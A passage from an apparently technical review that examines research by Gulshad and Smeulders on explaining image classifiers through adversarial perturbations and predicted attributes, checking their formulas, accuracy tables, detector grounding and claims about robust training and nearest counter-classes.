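IFGSM attacks only the general classifier, so it computes the perturbation without W. In their April 2019 paper, Gulshad and colleagues call this a black-box attack on the attribute model, meaning one made without access to the model's internal workings. The term makes the two models sound more separate than they are, because the attribute model takes its features from the network under attack.

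In a ResNet, the logits are also a linear function of the last features. Write U for the weights of that final layer and $d = \theta(\hat{x}) - \theta(x)$ for the change in features between the clean image $x$ and the perturbed image $\hat{x}$. The same change in features then alters both outputs:

$$\Delta Z = d^\top U, \qquad \Delta A = d^\top W$$

IFGSM changes the pixels to shift the logits so that the true class becomes less likely, and the attributes change as a by-product. Suppose one feature has large weights in U for telling Cardinals from Pine Grosbeaks but weights near zero in W. A perturbation that acts mainly on this feature would change the decision and leave the attributes almost unchanged. The attributes could also change while the class stays the same.

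The two sets of weights probably overlap somewhat, since both models learn to separate the same classes from the same photographs, but neither loss requires it. W learns from clean photographs, so the features of a perturbed image may lie outside the range where W's predictions are meaningful.

### The Cardinal example in numbers

Suppose the trained model predicts (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) for a clean photograph of a Cardinal. After the perturbation, it predicts (0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7).

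| Attribute | Cardinal vector | Pine Grosbeak vector | Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crested head | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Red beak | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Plain head | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Black beak | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The clean prediction is a straight-line distance of 0.32 from Cardinal and 1.70 from Pine Grosbeak. After perturbation, these distances are 1.30 and 0.71, so the nearest class changes to Pine Grosbeak.

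The prediction moved a distance of 1.0, and the two class vectors are 2.0 apart. Measured along the line from Cardinal to Pine Grosbeak, the prediction started at 0.3 and ended at 1.3. The class changes at the midpoint, 1.0, so a move of just over 0.7 would have been enough. Across whole datasets, Gulshad and Smeulders compare the distance moved with the distance between the class vectors.

The "nearest" class can mean the one with the highest compatibility score, as Akata and colleagues use it, or the one whose attribute vector is closest to the image's. Both measures give the same result in the example. Cardinal scores 1.7 and Pine Grosbeak 0.3 before the perturbation, and Pine Grosbeak scores 1.3 and Cardinal 0.7 after it. The two measures must agree when all class vectors have the same length, but otherwise they can differ. A third class with the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) would have the highest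 score for the perturbed image, 2.0, even though its distance of 1.05 is greater than Pine Grosbeak's. Extra attributes can raise a class's score even when the image seems to lack them.

### Choosing which attributes to show

A list of 312 changes would be no use as an explanation, so Gulshad and Smeulders select the attributes that discriminate best between the two classes. They use one rule for the clean image and another for the perturbed one. With $y$ as the true class, $c$ as the counter-class and $i$ as the attribute, the rules are:

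$$q = \arg\max_i \left(A_i(x) - \varphi_i(c)\right), \qquad p = \arg\max_i \left(A_i(\hat{x}) - \varphi_i(y)\right)$$

For the clean image, the rule picks the attribute whose prediction most exceeds its value in the counter-class vector. In the example, the four differences are 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8, so it picks "crested head". For the perturbed image, the rule compares the predictions with the true class instead. The differences are −0.6, −0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, so it picks "black beak".

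The resulting explanation is that the bird is a Cardinal because of its crested head and would be a Pine Grosbeak if it had a black beak. This switches from the head to the beak halfway through. Matching the contrasts in the original Cardinal example, crested against plain and red against black, requires taking the top two attributes from each list.

Each of these rules compares a single prediction with the vector of the other class. Neither formula contains both the clean and the perturbed prediction, so neither measures change, although Gulshad and Smeulders say in their 2021 article that the rules select the attributes that change most under the perturbation. In the example, all four attributes change by 0.5, so a rule based on change would produce a four-way tie.

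An attribute that doesn't change can come first on both lists. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.95 for "black wing" before and after the perturbation, and both class vectors have 0 for it. The difference between the prediction and the class vector is 0.95 both times, larger than for any other attribute. Something similar may have happened with an image of a Green Violetear, a hummingbird, that the perturbation moved to the Cape Glossy Starling class. The eyes change from green to olive and the bill from needle-shaped to dagger-shaped, but "blue throat" is on both lists. Ranking attributes by $A_i(x) - A_i(\hat{x})$ would have excluded unchanged ones.

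The subtraction also assumes that predictions and class vectors are on the same scale, which the ranking loss doesn't ensure. Multiplying W by 10 multiplies every score by 10, which keeps the classes in the same order and widens the right one's lead. But the predictions would then be so much larger than the class vectors that the rules would mostly pick the attribute with the highest prediction. The papers describe no rescaling step.

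For the analysis with boxes drawn on the images, the researchers kept the top 50 attributes for the birds, 50 for the coarse animal collection and 100 for the Large Attribute Dataset. That is 16 percent of the bird attributes, 59 percent of the 85 animal attributes and 28 percent of those in the Large Attribute Dataset, so the selection was much less strict for the animals.

### Grounding the attributes in the image

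A prediction of 0.7 for "black beak" does not show which part of the picture it came from, or whether the picture contains a black beak. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) raised the same concern about systems that explain a classification in sentences. Such a system can learn that Cardinals usually have red beaks and mention a red beak without using the image. The paper's remedy was grounding, which means finding the part of the image that matches each phrase and drawing a box around it.

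Gulshad and Smeulders ground attributes with Faster R-CNN, an object detector that they run separately from the two classifiers. Anderson, He and colleagues (2017), in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering*, describe the version they use. It works in two stages:

1. A small network goes over the image's features position by position. At each position, it tries boxes of several sizes and shapes, scores how likely each is to contain an object of any kind, and adjusts the edges. Where boxes overlap heavily, the detector keeps only the one with the highest score.
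2. For each remaining box, the detector reduces the features inside it to a small grid of fixed size. From this grid it predicts what the object is and adjusts the box again.

Anderson and colleagues added an output for attributes to the detector. It combines a box's average features with a code for the type of object, and gives a probability for each attribute and for "no attributes". This produces labels such as "brown bird". The original detector dates from 2015, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still describes it as a leading choice for detection tasks that need high accuracy.

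The attribute probabilities sum to 1, so a higher probability for one attribute leaves less for the others, even when several are correct. For example, if a bird is both brown and small, a higher probability for "brown" leaves less for "small". *Decoupled Box Proposal and Featurization with Ultrafine-Grained Semantic Labels Improve Image Captioning* (2019) describes a detector of the same design, in which a training object may have up to 16 attributes.

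The detector learned 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes from *Visual Genome* (2016), a collection of about 108,000 images that thousands of crowd workers described. Gulshad and Smeulders chose a ready-made detector because none of their three datasets came with boxes around body parts.

The method grounds an attribute by searching for it among those the detector has assigned to its boxes. If the attribute is there, the method draws the box; if not, it lists the attribute in grey. In the paper's Cardinal illustration, "crested head" and "red beak" get boxes while "plain head" and "black beak" do not, which the paper explains by a lack of visual evidence for the last two.

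That explanation is reasonable for a Cardinal, but a box can be missing for other reasons. The detector may have missed the attribute, or its vocabulary may not include it. The bird list includes "bill length same as head", which compares two body parts and is unlikely to match any label for a single box. Hendricks and colleagues caution that ready-made grounding models can be unreliable on new kinds of images, and close-ups of 200 bird species are a new kind for this detector. The matching rule is also unclear. The formula compares only attributes, but the detector labels a red beak with both an attribute, "red", and an object, "beak". A rule that ignored the object could put the box for "red beak" on a red wing.

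Hendricks and colleagues instead used a grounding model that compared a phrase with every candidate box and always returned the best match, along with a score. They found that these scores were hard to compare across body parts, since a correct match for "yellow belly" could score much lower than one for "yellow eye". So they trained another model, the phrase-critic, to check whether a whole explanation fitted the image. Its training examples included sentences they made false by swapping an attribute, such as changing a red head to a black one. Gulshad and Smeulders cite this work as the example they followed for showing attributes on images, but their lookup has no phrase-critic.

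Errors in the boxes' positions are easier to check. Hendricks and colleagues used the bird dataset's keypoints, which mark the approximate location of each body part, to measure how precisely their boxes were placed. Gulshad and Smeulders could have done the same for their bird photographs.

The detector also processes the perturbed image. It uses a different network from the general classifier, and the perturbation was not designed to fool it. But perturbations often carry over from one network to another, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013, so the attack could cause a missing or misplaced box. Running the detector on the clean image and looking up the counter-class attributes there would rule this out, because both images show the same bird.

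### Finding a real bird of the counter-class

The last part of the explanation is a photograph of a real bird from the counter-class, which Gulshad and Smeulders call a counter-example. It gives people something to look at, since the perturbed photograph still looks like the original species. The algorithm goes through all the photographs $x_m$ of the counter-class and returns the one whose predicted attributes are closest to those of the perturbed image:

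$$s = \arg\min_{m:\,y_m = c} \left\| A(\hat{x}) - A(x_m) \right\|_2$$

The bird collection has about 60 photographs per species, so the search takes about 60 comparisons. In the four-attribute example, suppose one photograph of a Pine Grosbeak has the prediction (0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 0.8) and another has (0, 0, 1, 1). Their distances from the perturbed Cardinal are 0.20 and 0.71. The algorithm returns the first, although the second matches the class vector exactly. It tends to return birds that share something with the original photograph rather than typical members of the counter-class.

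This is useful when the members of a species look different from one another. Gulshad and Smeulders demonstrate it with photographs of a male and a female Mallard, which the perturbation moved to the Red-breasted Merganser class. Males and females look different in both species. The algorithm returned male mergansers for the male Mallard and female mergansers for the female. Photographs chosen at random from the merganser class did not reliably match the Mallard's sex.

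Attributes can tell male and female Mallards apart even though the two sexes share a class vector, because the algorithm compares predictions for individual photographs rather than class vectors, and these predictions can differ within a species. Training pulls all Mallards towards the same vector, but it stops pulling a photograph once the right class leads by 1 point, so differences between males and females can remain.

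The demonstration covers one pair of species, and the papers don't report how often the sexes match over a larger set. Random choice is also easier to beat than the same search using the clean Mallard's attributes, which also carry information about its sex. In the four-attribute example, the clean Cardinal lies 1.20 from the first Pine Grosbeak and 1.70 from the second, so the search picks the same photograph as it does with the perturbed image. If that were common, the perturbation would be needed to choose the species but not the bird within it.

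## What did the experiments on animals, objects and birds find?

Gulshad and her co-authors ran much the same experiment in each of their papers between 2019 and 2021. They fine-tuned ResNet-152, an existing 152-layer network, by continuing its training on the photographs they wanted it to classify. They then perturbed the test photographs with IFGSM at budgets of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.12 and compared the predicted attributes before and after. They did this separately for Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), the Large Attribute Dataset (LAD) and Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB).

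| Collection | Classes | Attributes | Training photographs | Validation photographs | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 50 | 85 | 22,206 | 5,599 | 9,517 |
| LAD | 230 | 359 | 40,957 | 13,653 | 23,407 |
| CUB | 200 | 312 | 5,395 | 599 | 5,794 |

The bird classes are more alike than those in the other two collections, and they also have fewer training photographs. The network was trained on about 444 photographs per class in AwA2 and 178 in LAD, but only 27 per bird species. Having so few examples may by itself make the network easier to fool. The researchers attribute most differences between the bird and animal results to how alike the classes are, but their design can't separate that cause from the shortage of photographs.

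### Accuracy before and after the perturbation

Attributes explain little if the model that predicts them is a poor classifier, so the researchers first compared the two classifiers on clean photographs. The table shows the percentage of test photographs each classified correctly, and the general classifier's accuracy under the smallest untargeted perturbation.

| Collection | General classifier, clean | Attribute-based classifier, clean | General classifier, ε = 0.01 |
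|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 93.53 | 93.83 | 70.54 |
| LAD | 80.00 | 82.77 | 50.00 |
| CUB | 81.00 | 76.90 | 31.00 |

Gulshad and Smeulders concluded in 2020 that the two classifiers perform equally well. That is fair for AwA2, where the gap is 0.30 points and a different sample of test photographs could shift either classifier's accuracy by about half a point. It is less fair for the birds, where the attribute-based classifier gets 4.1 percentage points fewer right, or about 238 photographs, and a different sample would shift either accuracy by only about one point. None of the papers reports error bars or how many times the researchers trained each network, so readers can't tell how much the results vary between training runs.

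The smallest perturbation, 0.01, lowered the general classifier's accuracy by 23 points on AwA2, 30 on LAD and 50 on CUB. It changed the answer for roughly a quarter of the AwA2 photographs that the network had classified correctly, and for more than three-fifths of the birds. The other photographs stayed in their class, so they had no counter-class, and the method could not supply the second half of the explanation without a larger perturbation. Fewer photographs keep their class at larger budgets. In April 2019, Gulshad and colleagues reported that accuracy on AwA2 fell to about 5 percent at a budget of 0.12.

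On AwA2 and LAD, the attribute-based classifier lost about as much accuracy as the general one. On the birds it lost only about 20 points, falling to roughly 57 percent, while the general classifier fell to 31 percent. So for at least a quarter of the bird photographs, the general classifier got the species wrong while the predicted attributes still matched the true species best. This counts against the claim that attributes indicate the counter-class.

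Gulshad and Smeulders take the fall in accuracy as evidence that the attribute values move towards those of the new class. The fall isn't enough to establish this, because accuracy only measures how often images are assigned to their true class. If the general classifier calls a perturbed Cardinal a Pine Grosbeak and the attributes are closest to those of a Scarlet Tanager, both accuracies fall even though the two classifiers chose different classes. The relevant figure is how often they choose the same wrong class, which none of the papers reports.

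The researchers say the attribute-based classifier held up better on the birds because bird species share many attributes, so a large number of them must change before the class does. In October 2019, Gulshad and colleagues added that CUB has 9 percent more attributes per class than AwA2. The number of attributes is unlikely to be the main reason, because LAD has the longest attribute list of the three and its attribute-based classifier fell as far as the general one. IFGSM attacked only the general classifier in all three collections, so that alone does not explain why the birds were different.

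### How far the attributes moved

The researchers also measured the change in the attributes directly. They kept the photographs that were right when clean and wrong when perturbed, and calculated two distances for each:

$$d_1 = \left\|A(x) - A(\hat{x})\right\|_2, \qquad d_2 = \left\|\varphi(y) - \varphi(c)\right\|_2$$

The distance $d_1$ is how far the predicted attributes moved, and $d_2$ is how far apart the vectors of the true class and the counter-class are. The 2019 papers used only the top 20 percent of the attributes, which is 17 of 85 for AwA2 and about 62 of 312 for the birds.

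On AwA2, $d_1$ was smaller than $d_2$. Gulshad and colleagues described the attributes as moving towards the wrong class, but not completely. They found the same on LAD in April 2019. On the birds, the two sets of distances overlapped, so the attributes typically moved about as far as the class vectors were apart. The papers plot the distributions but give no averages.

A partial move should be expected, since the attribute-based classifier changes its answer once the prediction passes the midpoint between two class vectors. The bird result may be partly due to $d_2$. Suppose the vectors for zebra and wolf are 3 apart and the prediction moves by 1.2, while the vectors for two sparrow species are 1 apart and the prediction moves by 0.9. The sparrow prediction covers 90 percent of the gap and the zebra prediction only 40 percent, but the zebra prediction moves further. Since bird species have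 similar vectors, the distances could overlap on CUB even if the birds' attributes changed no more than the animals' did.

The comparison also ignores direction. In the Cardinal example from the previous section, the prediction moves a distance of 1.0 towards Pine Grosbeak. A move of the same length directly away from Pine Grosbeak would give the same $d_1$.

In April 2019, Gulshad and colleagues ran a better test, which accounts for the direction of the change but doesn't appear in the later papers. They compared each perturbed image's attributes with the vectors for the true and wrong classes, and found that most were closer to the wrong class. They don't specify which classifier's mistakes they used to select the images, and the strength of the evidence depends on this. If they used the attribute-based classifier's mistakes, the result is almost guaranteed, because that classifier chooses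 the class with the nearest vector. If they used the general classifier's mistakes, the result is evidence that the attributes tend to change in line with its decision.

### Two readings of the bird result

The papers give two explanations for the overlap on the birds that are hard to reconcile. In April 2019, Gulshad and colleagues wrote that images from fine-grained classes are more susceptible to attack and that their attributes change significantly as a result. From October 2019 onwards, the explanation was that a bird's attributes need to change significantly before the network misclassifies it, which implies that birds are hard to attack.

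Each interpretation fits the results of one of the two models. The general classifier was most vulnerable on the birds, where it lost 50 points, while the attribute-based classifier lost only 20. But the distances can't show how far the attributes had to move to change the class, because IFGSM continues until its steps run out, and the attributes may keep moving long after the class has changed. Measuring that would require attacking the attribute-based classifier itself and stopping as soon as its prediction changed.

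Researchers have since attacked such models directly. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) describes attacks on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts from an image and then the class from those concepts, much as the attribute-based classifier does. On CUB, small changes to the pixels altered the concepts and caused misclassifications. A new training method raised the size of the smallest successful perturbation from 0.46 to over 4,200. A jump that large may mean that the search failed to find smaller perturbations that still exist. In *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), Peng, Ye and colleagues attacked three recent attribute-based models, each built on a different type of network, and found all of them vulnerable. An attacker could change the predicted class by erasing or introducing attributes. The modest fall on the birds in 2019 is therefore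 weak evidence that bird attributes are hard to change, since nobody had tried to change them.

In April 2019, Gulshad and colleagues also concluded that the attribute-based classifier is more robust overall than the general one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with more careful statistics in *Interpretable but Fragile?*. They built a standard classifier and a concept bottleneck model on the same network, ResNet-50, and showed both the same generated images. They then altered either the generator's input or some of the concepts it used to make the image, and counted how often each model changed its answer. They repeated this on five random subsets of 200 images.

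On the birds, the concept bottleneck model changed its answer more often than the standard classifier at every strength of perturbation. After a correction for running many tests, only the difference with five altered concepts remained statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, which has ten broad classes, both models hardly ever changed their answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that predicting concepts first does not alone make a classifier more robust. The result does not contradict the 2019 measurements, which used pixel-level attacks, but it is evidence against generalizing them to all attribute-based models.

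### Attacks on randomly chosen classes

In their 2021 article, Gulshad and Smeulders report results for targeted attacks in which they picked the target class at random. These are for a budget of 0.06:

| Collection | General classifier, clean | General classifier, attacked | Points lost by the general classifier | Points lost by the attribute-based classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 93 | 72 | 21 | about 25 |
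| LAD | 80 | 58 | 22 | about 29 |
| CUB | 81 | 39 | 42 | about 23 |

Even when allowed perturbations six times as large, these attacks left the general classifier more accurate than the untargeted attacks did at 0.01. Gulshad and Smeulders repeat the explanation from April 2019 that a random class may be very far away.

The table doesn't directly measure whether the targeted attacks succeeded, because accuracy falls whenever an image leaves its true class, even if it doesn't reach its target. For example, a photograph of a cuckoo aimed at a kingfisher class would still lower accuracy if it ended up as a different cuckoo. The article doesn't report how many images reached their targets, so the true success rate may have been lower than these figures suggest.

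On AwA2 and LAD, the attribute-based classifier lost more accuracy than the general classifier, which was the one under attack. It fell to about 69 percent on AwA2, compared with 72 percent for the general classifier, and to about 54 percent on LAD, compared with 58 percent. So for at least 3 or 4 photographs in every 100, the attributes best matched a wrong class although the general classifier was still right. Someone relying on the attributes of these photographs would have thought the decision had changed.

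Gulshad and Smeulders conclude that untargeted attacks give better explanations than attacks aimed at random classes, partly because untargeted attacks reduce the attribute-based classifier's accuracy more. But a larger drop in accuracy only shows that more photographs were misclassified, not that the attributes explain the change of class better. A better argument is that contrasting two similar birds is more useful than contrasting dissimilar ones, such as a cuckoo and a kingfisher. They rely on examples to support this.

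### Which attributes the detector could find

In the perturbed images, the separate object detector that draws boxes around attributes usually found those that the true class and the counter-class share. In one bird photograph from the 2019 papers, it found "brown wing", "long wing" and "long tail", which fit both species, but not the brown colour or the multicoloured breast of the counter-class. In an AwA2 image, it found "is black" but not "has claws". In a perturbed image of a strawberry that the network classified as a mango, it did not find "has nutlets" or "is big".

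Gulshad and colleagues conclude that the missing boxes belong to attributes that are not in the picture. This is plausible for the claws, but "is big" describes the fruit relative to other things, so no box on a single photograph could show whether it is true.

A targeted attack provides a clearer counterexample. Gulshad and Smeulders moved an image of a black-billed cuckoo to the white-breasted kingfisher class, and the detector found none of the attributes predicted for the perturbed image, which they explain by a lack of visual evidence. But one of the missing attributes was "brown back", and the attributes for the clean photograph included a brown head, brown wings and a brown tail. A bird like that very probably has a brown back too, so the detector seems to have missed something that was there.

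The detector also drew a box for "black tail" in the wrong place on an image that had been moved to the rose-breasted grosbeak class. Gulshad and Smeulders treat this as further support for their account, because the black tail belongs to the counter-class and is absent from the picture. By this reasoning, a missing box and a misplaced box both confirm that the attribute is absent, and only a correct box could count against it. In their 2021 article, the bird that moves to the grosbeak class is a red-headed woodpecker, and another example lists "black tail" as an attribute of a correctly classified red-headed woodpecker. If the misplaced box was also on an image of a red-headed woodpecker, "black tail" does not distinguish the two species.

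The papers show only a handful of these images and don't report how often the detector found attributes of the true class, the counter-class or both. All four papers describe attributes as understandable or intuitive to humans, but none includes an experiment that tests the explanations on people, for example by having them read an explanation and predict what the network will do.

### The robust network

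In the remaining experiments, the researchers used adversarial training to make the network harder to fool, then checked whether the attributes returned to those of the true class. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly perturbed the training photographs against the current version of the network, using projected gradient descent, a close relative of IFGSM, and trained the network to classify both the perturbed and clean images correctly. They then trained a new attribute-based classifier on the robust network's features.

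The printed formula for this training contains a slip. With $J$ for the classification loss, $y$ for the true class and $c$ for the wrong class that the network predicts for the perturbed image $\hat{x}$, the formula amounts to:

$$J_{\text{training}} = \lambda\,J(x, y) + (1-\lambda)\,J(\hat{x}, c)$$

The number λ sets the balance between clean and perturbed images. Minimising the last term as printed would train the network to call a perturbed Cardinal a Pine Grosbeak, which is the mistake the training is supposed to remove. The label in that term should be $y$. All four papers contain this error, but it is probably a misprint, because a network trained this way could hardly have produced the results below.

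At a perturbation budget of 0.01, the general classifier's accuracy on perturbed AwA2 images rose from 70.54 percent with the standard network to 92.15 percent with the robust one. On LAD it rose from 50 to 78 percent, and on the birds by about 31 points, to roughly 62 percent. The attribute-based classifier gained about 18 points on AwA2 and 22 on LAD, but only 7 on the birds. Gulshad and colleagues again explain the small gain by the number of attributes that would have to change back. The gain is also small partly because this classifier had lost only 20 points on the birds. Still, it regained about a third of that loss, compared with most of its loss on AwA2 and LAD.

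The robust network was less accurate on ordinary photographs. In April 2019, Gulshad and colleagues reported that training with a budget of 0.12 raised accuracy on perturbed AwA2 images from about 5 to 83 percent but lowered it on unperturbed ones from about 93 to 89 percent, or about 380 more mistakes on the 9,517 test photographs. The later papers do not mention this drop.

To show that the attributes return to the true class, the researchers took perturbed images that the standard network got wrong and the robust network got right. They measured the distance between the two networks' predicted attributes and found the same pattern as between clean and perturbed images. They concluded that perturbed images behave like clean ones on the robust network. However, the two networks were trained separately and may predict different attributes even for an unperturbed photograph. Without measuring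 that difference, one can't tell how much of the distance is due to the attack.

When the standard network mistook a perturbed lazuli bunting for an evening grosbeak, "blue head" dropped out of the leading attributes. With the robust network, "blue head" returned to the list, and the detector found it in the picture. Gulshad and Smeulders regard this return as a sign that the directed perturbation is reliable. It also creates a difficulty for the method, because an image that stays in its true class has no counter-class. On AwA2, the robust network still classified 92% of perturbed images correctly, so at that perturbation budget the method could explain few of its decisions by comparison with a counter-class.

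Robust training recovered less accuracy under the randomly targeted attacks. At a budget of 0.06, the gains were about 12 points on AwA2, 14 on the birds and 16 on LAD, less than half the gains under untargeted attacks. Gulshad and Smeulders infer that an image is harder to correct when the attack has moved it to a class that looks very different. In April 2019, however, Gulshad and colleagues found that the robust network reached almost the same accuracy under both kinds of attack. This suggests a simpler explanation, that there was less accuracy to recover because the targeted attacks had removed less.

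### The robust ratio

In October 2019, Gulshad and colleagues proposed a measure of how much adversarial training helps, which they called the robust ratio. It compares two losses of accuracy, both measured from the standard network's accuracy on clean images. $L_S$ is the standard network's loss under attack, and $L_R$ is the loss that remains with the robust network:

$$R = \frac{L_R}{L_S}$$

They describe $R$ as the fraction of the accuracy that the robust network recovers, but the formula gives the fraction that is still missing. For AwA2 at a budget of 0.01, $L_R$ is 93.53 − 92.15 = 1.38 and $L_S$ is 93.53 − 70.54 = 22.99, so $R$ is about 0.06. This means the robust network has recovered 94 percent of the lost accuracy.

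| Collection, ε = 0.01 | Points lost by the standard network | Points still lost by the robust network | Robust ratio | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 22.99 | 1.38 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| LAD | 30 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| CUB | 50 | about 19 | about 0.38 | about 0.62 |

The reported improvement on the birds, "≈31% higher" than on AwA2, is ambiguous. It is much more likely to mean a total gain of 31 points than a gain 31 points larger than the one on AwA2. Under the second reading, the robust network would classify about 84 percent of the perturbed birds correctly, which is more than the standard network achieves on clean ones.

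The slip affects two of the paper's conclusions. Gulshad and colleagues report that the "ability to robustify" a network is higher for the birds than for the other collections, and that it increases with the size of the perturbation. The ratio is highest for the birds, but a higher ratio means that robust training worked less well. On AwA2, the ratio also rises with the budget, from 0.06 at 0.01 to about 0.11 at 0.12, using the approximate accuracies from April 2019 for the larger budget. The share of accuracy recovered therefore fell from 94 to about 89 percent. On these figures, the bird network was the hardest to make robust and larger perturbations made the task harder, the opposite of what the paper concludes.

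Gulshad and Smeulders repeated both conclusions in a 2020 paper without printing the formula, so a reader of that paper alone could not have found the mistake. Their 2021 article leaves the ratio out.

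## Does the perturbation really reach the nearest class?

In October 2019, Gulshad and colleagues acknowledged that perturbed images from AwA2 and LAD, the two coarse-grained datasets, do not necessarily end up in the most similar class. They wrote that the bird images were different because bird species resemble one another more. In January 2020, Gulshad and Smeulders claimed that the perturbation moves an image to the closest counter-class, and made no exception for AwA2 and LAD. But the same paper says that the method explains moves into "similar classes or dissimilar classes". One of its examples is a zebra that becomes a wolf, although AwA2 also contains horses, which look more like zebras than wolves do.

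Some of the published bird examples don't fit the claim either. The painted bunting became a herring gull even though the collection has two other bunting species, and the Green Violetear became a starling even though there are three other hummingbirds. The researchers chose these images as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such moves happen.

None of this refutes the claim if "closest" refers to pixel values. Wolf may be the nearest class to that photograph of a zebra, however odd that looks to a person. But Gulshad and Smeulders define closeness by attributes in their 2021 article, and under that definition the concession contradicts the claim. They first write that an untargeted attack leads to any other class, "which could be a closer class". In the next paragraph, they explain their accuracy results by stating that untargeted attacks do lead to closer classes, but accuracy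 alone can't show which class an image reached.

### How a fixed budget can overshoot

Untargeted IFGSM can miss the nearest class by moving the image in the wrong direction from the start, as in the four-class example. It can also start in the right direction but move the image too far, because the cross-entropy loss keeps growing after the image crosses the first decision boundary.

Suppose a classifier with linear logits starts with scores of 6 for Cardinal, 5 for Pine Grosbeak and 2 for Scarlet Tanager. Every step of IFGSM changes the pixels in the same direction. For each 0.01 of change, Cardinal's score falls by 0.5, Pine Grosbeak's stays at 5 and Scarlet Tanager's rises by 0.6.

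| Change to each pixel value | Cardinal | Pine Grosbeak | Scarlet Tanager | Prediction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Cardinal | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 | Cardinal | 0.51 |
| 0.03 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 | Pine Grosbeak | 1.15 |
| 0.06 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 | Scarlet Tanager | 3.08 |
| 0.12 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 9.2 | Scarlet Tanager | 9.21 |

The predicted class changes from Cardinal to Pine Grosbeak at a budget of 0.02, then to Scarlet Tanager at 0.05. An experimenter using the three budgets from the founding experiments (0.01, 0.06 and 0.12) would record Cardinal, Scarlet Tanager and Scarlet Tanager, and would miss Pine Grosbeak, the nearest class.

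It is hard to say how common overshoot is. Once Pine Grosbeak is the most probable class, it usually has the largest influence on the next step, which tends to keep the image in that class. Overshoot requires the same pixel changes to raise a third class's logit even more, as they do in the example. An experimenter could measure how often this happens by recording the predicted class after every step, which takes almost no extra computation because the network already computes its logits each time.

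The budgets in the bird experiments left room for overshoot. Most of the correctly classified bird photographs changed class at a budget of 0.01. For those photographs, a budget of 0.06 allows at least six times the necessary change, and 0.12 allows at least twelve times.

DeepFool avoids most of this problem because it stops as soon as the class changes. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used it to estimate how far images lie from the boundary at each stage of training, since computing the exact distance is in general intractable for a deep network. On three datasets of small images, the average distance rose sharply after the first pass through the training data and then declined, even late in training when error rates were low. Adversarial training largely prevented the decline. This suggests that a fixed perturbation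 budget carries an image further past the first boundary in a fully trained standard network than in one whose training stopped early.

Researchers still use a fixed number of steps to attack newer models such as CLIP, which encodes images and texts as lists of numbers and gives an image the label whose text is most similar to it. *ATAC* (2025) describes the standard attack on CLIP, which runs for a chosen number of steps and keeps the final image. *CLIPure* (2025) reports that attacked images are abnormally similar to the wrong category, compared with how similar clean images are to their best matches. An image that had only just crossed a boundary would be almost equally similar to two categories. The pattern therefore fits an attack that continues well past the boundary, but it doesn't show whether the image crossed a second one.

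With CLIP, the nearest class also depends on which classes the user lists. The user writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a cardinal", and the model chooses among those texts. Adding a species to the list can introduce a closer wrong class, even if the model and the photograph stay the same.

### Where perturbed ImageNet images landed

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, tallied the classes that networks assigned to perturbed images. They kept the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. Five of the networks were convolutional, including a ResNet-50, and two were vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

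They attacked each image on one network, targeting a selected wrong class, and then checked how the other networks classified the altered image. A case counted as an untargeted transfer when a second network chose a class that was neither the true class nor the target. They collected 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred, about 15 for each original image. They made 173,549 of these with projected gradient descent, a close relative of IFGSM, and the rest with Carlini and Wagner's attack.

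Of these examples, 71.1 percent landed in one of the five classes that the second network ranked highest for the clean image, and 59.6 percent in one of the top three. The true class always ranks first, so the top five include only four wrong classes and the top three only two. A random choice among the 999 wrong classes would have given 0.4 and 0.2 percent. The two attacks gave almost the same result for the top five, 71.5 and 70.5 percent, even though one limits the l∞ norm and the other minimises the l2 norm.

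This is good evidence that perturbed images tend to land in classes that a network already ranked highly, but weaker evidence that they land in the nearest class. Nearly three in ten examples landed outside the top five, and the 59.6 percent is split between the runner-up and the class below it. Ranking classes by logit also isn't the same as ranking them by distance, as the four-class example showed, where the runner-up was unreachable.

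Ozbulak and colleagues also used ImageNet's hierarchy, which groups classes by meaning, to count how many examples stayed within their group. The table compares some of their results with a random choice among the 999 wrong classes.

| Group | Classes in the group | Stayed in the group (%) | Random choice (%) | Landed in the clean top five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6 | 12.9 | 75.7 |
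| Birds | 59 | 71.4 | 5.8 | 71.3 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3 | 1.2 | 75.9 |
| Fruit | 16 | 32.6 | 1.5 | 63.9 |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 62.2 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 63.8 |

The bird result is encouraging for an explanation method whose best examples are birds. But ImageNet's bird classes are much more varied than 200 species from a single field guide, so an image could move from a hen to an ostrich and still count as staying among the birds. The percentages also depend heavily on group size. Aircraft images stayed within their group far less often than dog images did, but still about 50 times as often as chance would predict, compared with less than 7 times for dogs.

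Mechanisms are the most informative case. Perturbed images of mechanisms were hardly ever classified as other mechanisms, yet 63.8 percent moved to a class in the network's top five for the clean image. The network's likely alternatives for a mechanism were evidently not other mechanisms. Things grouped by meaning need not look alike in photographs, which may also partly explain why the original researchers found that images moved to dissimilar classes in their coarse-grained datasets. A class that the network plausibly confuses with the original can therefore be a poor contrast for a person.

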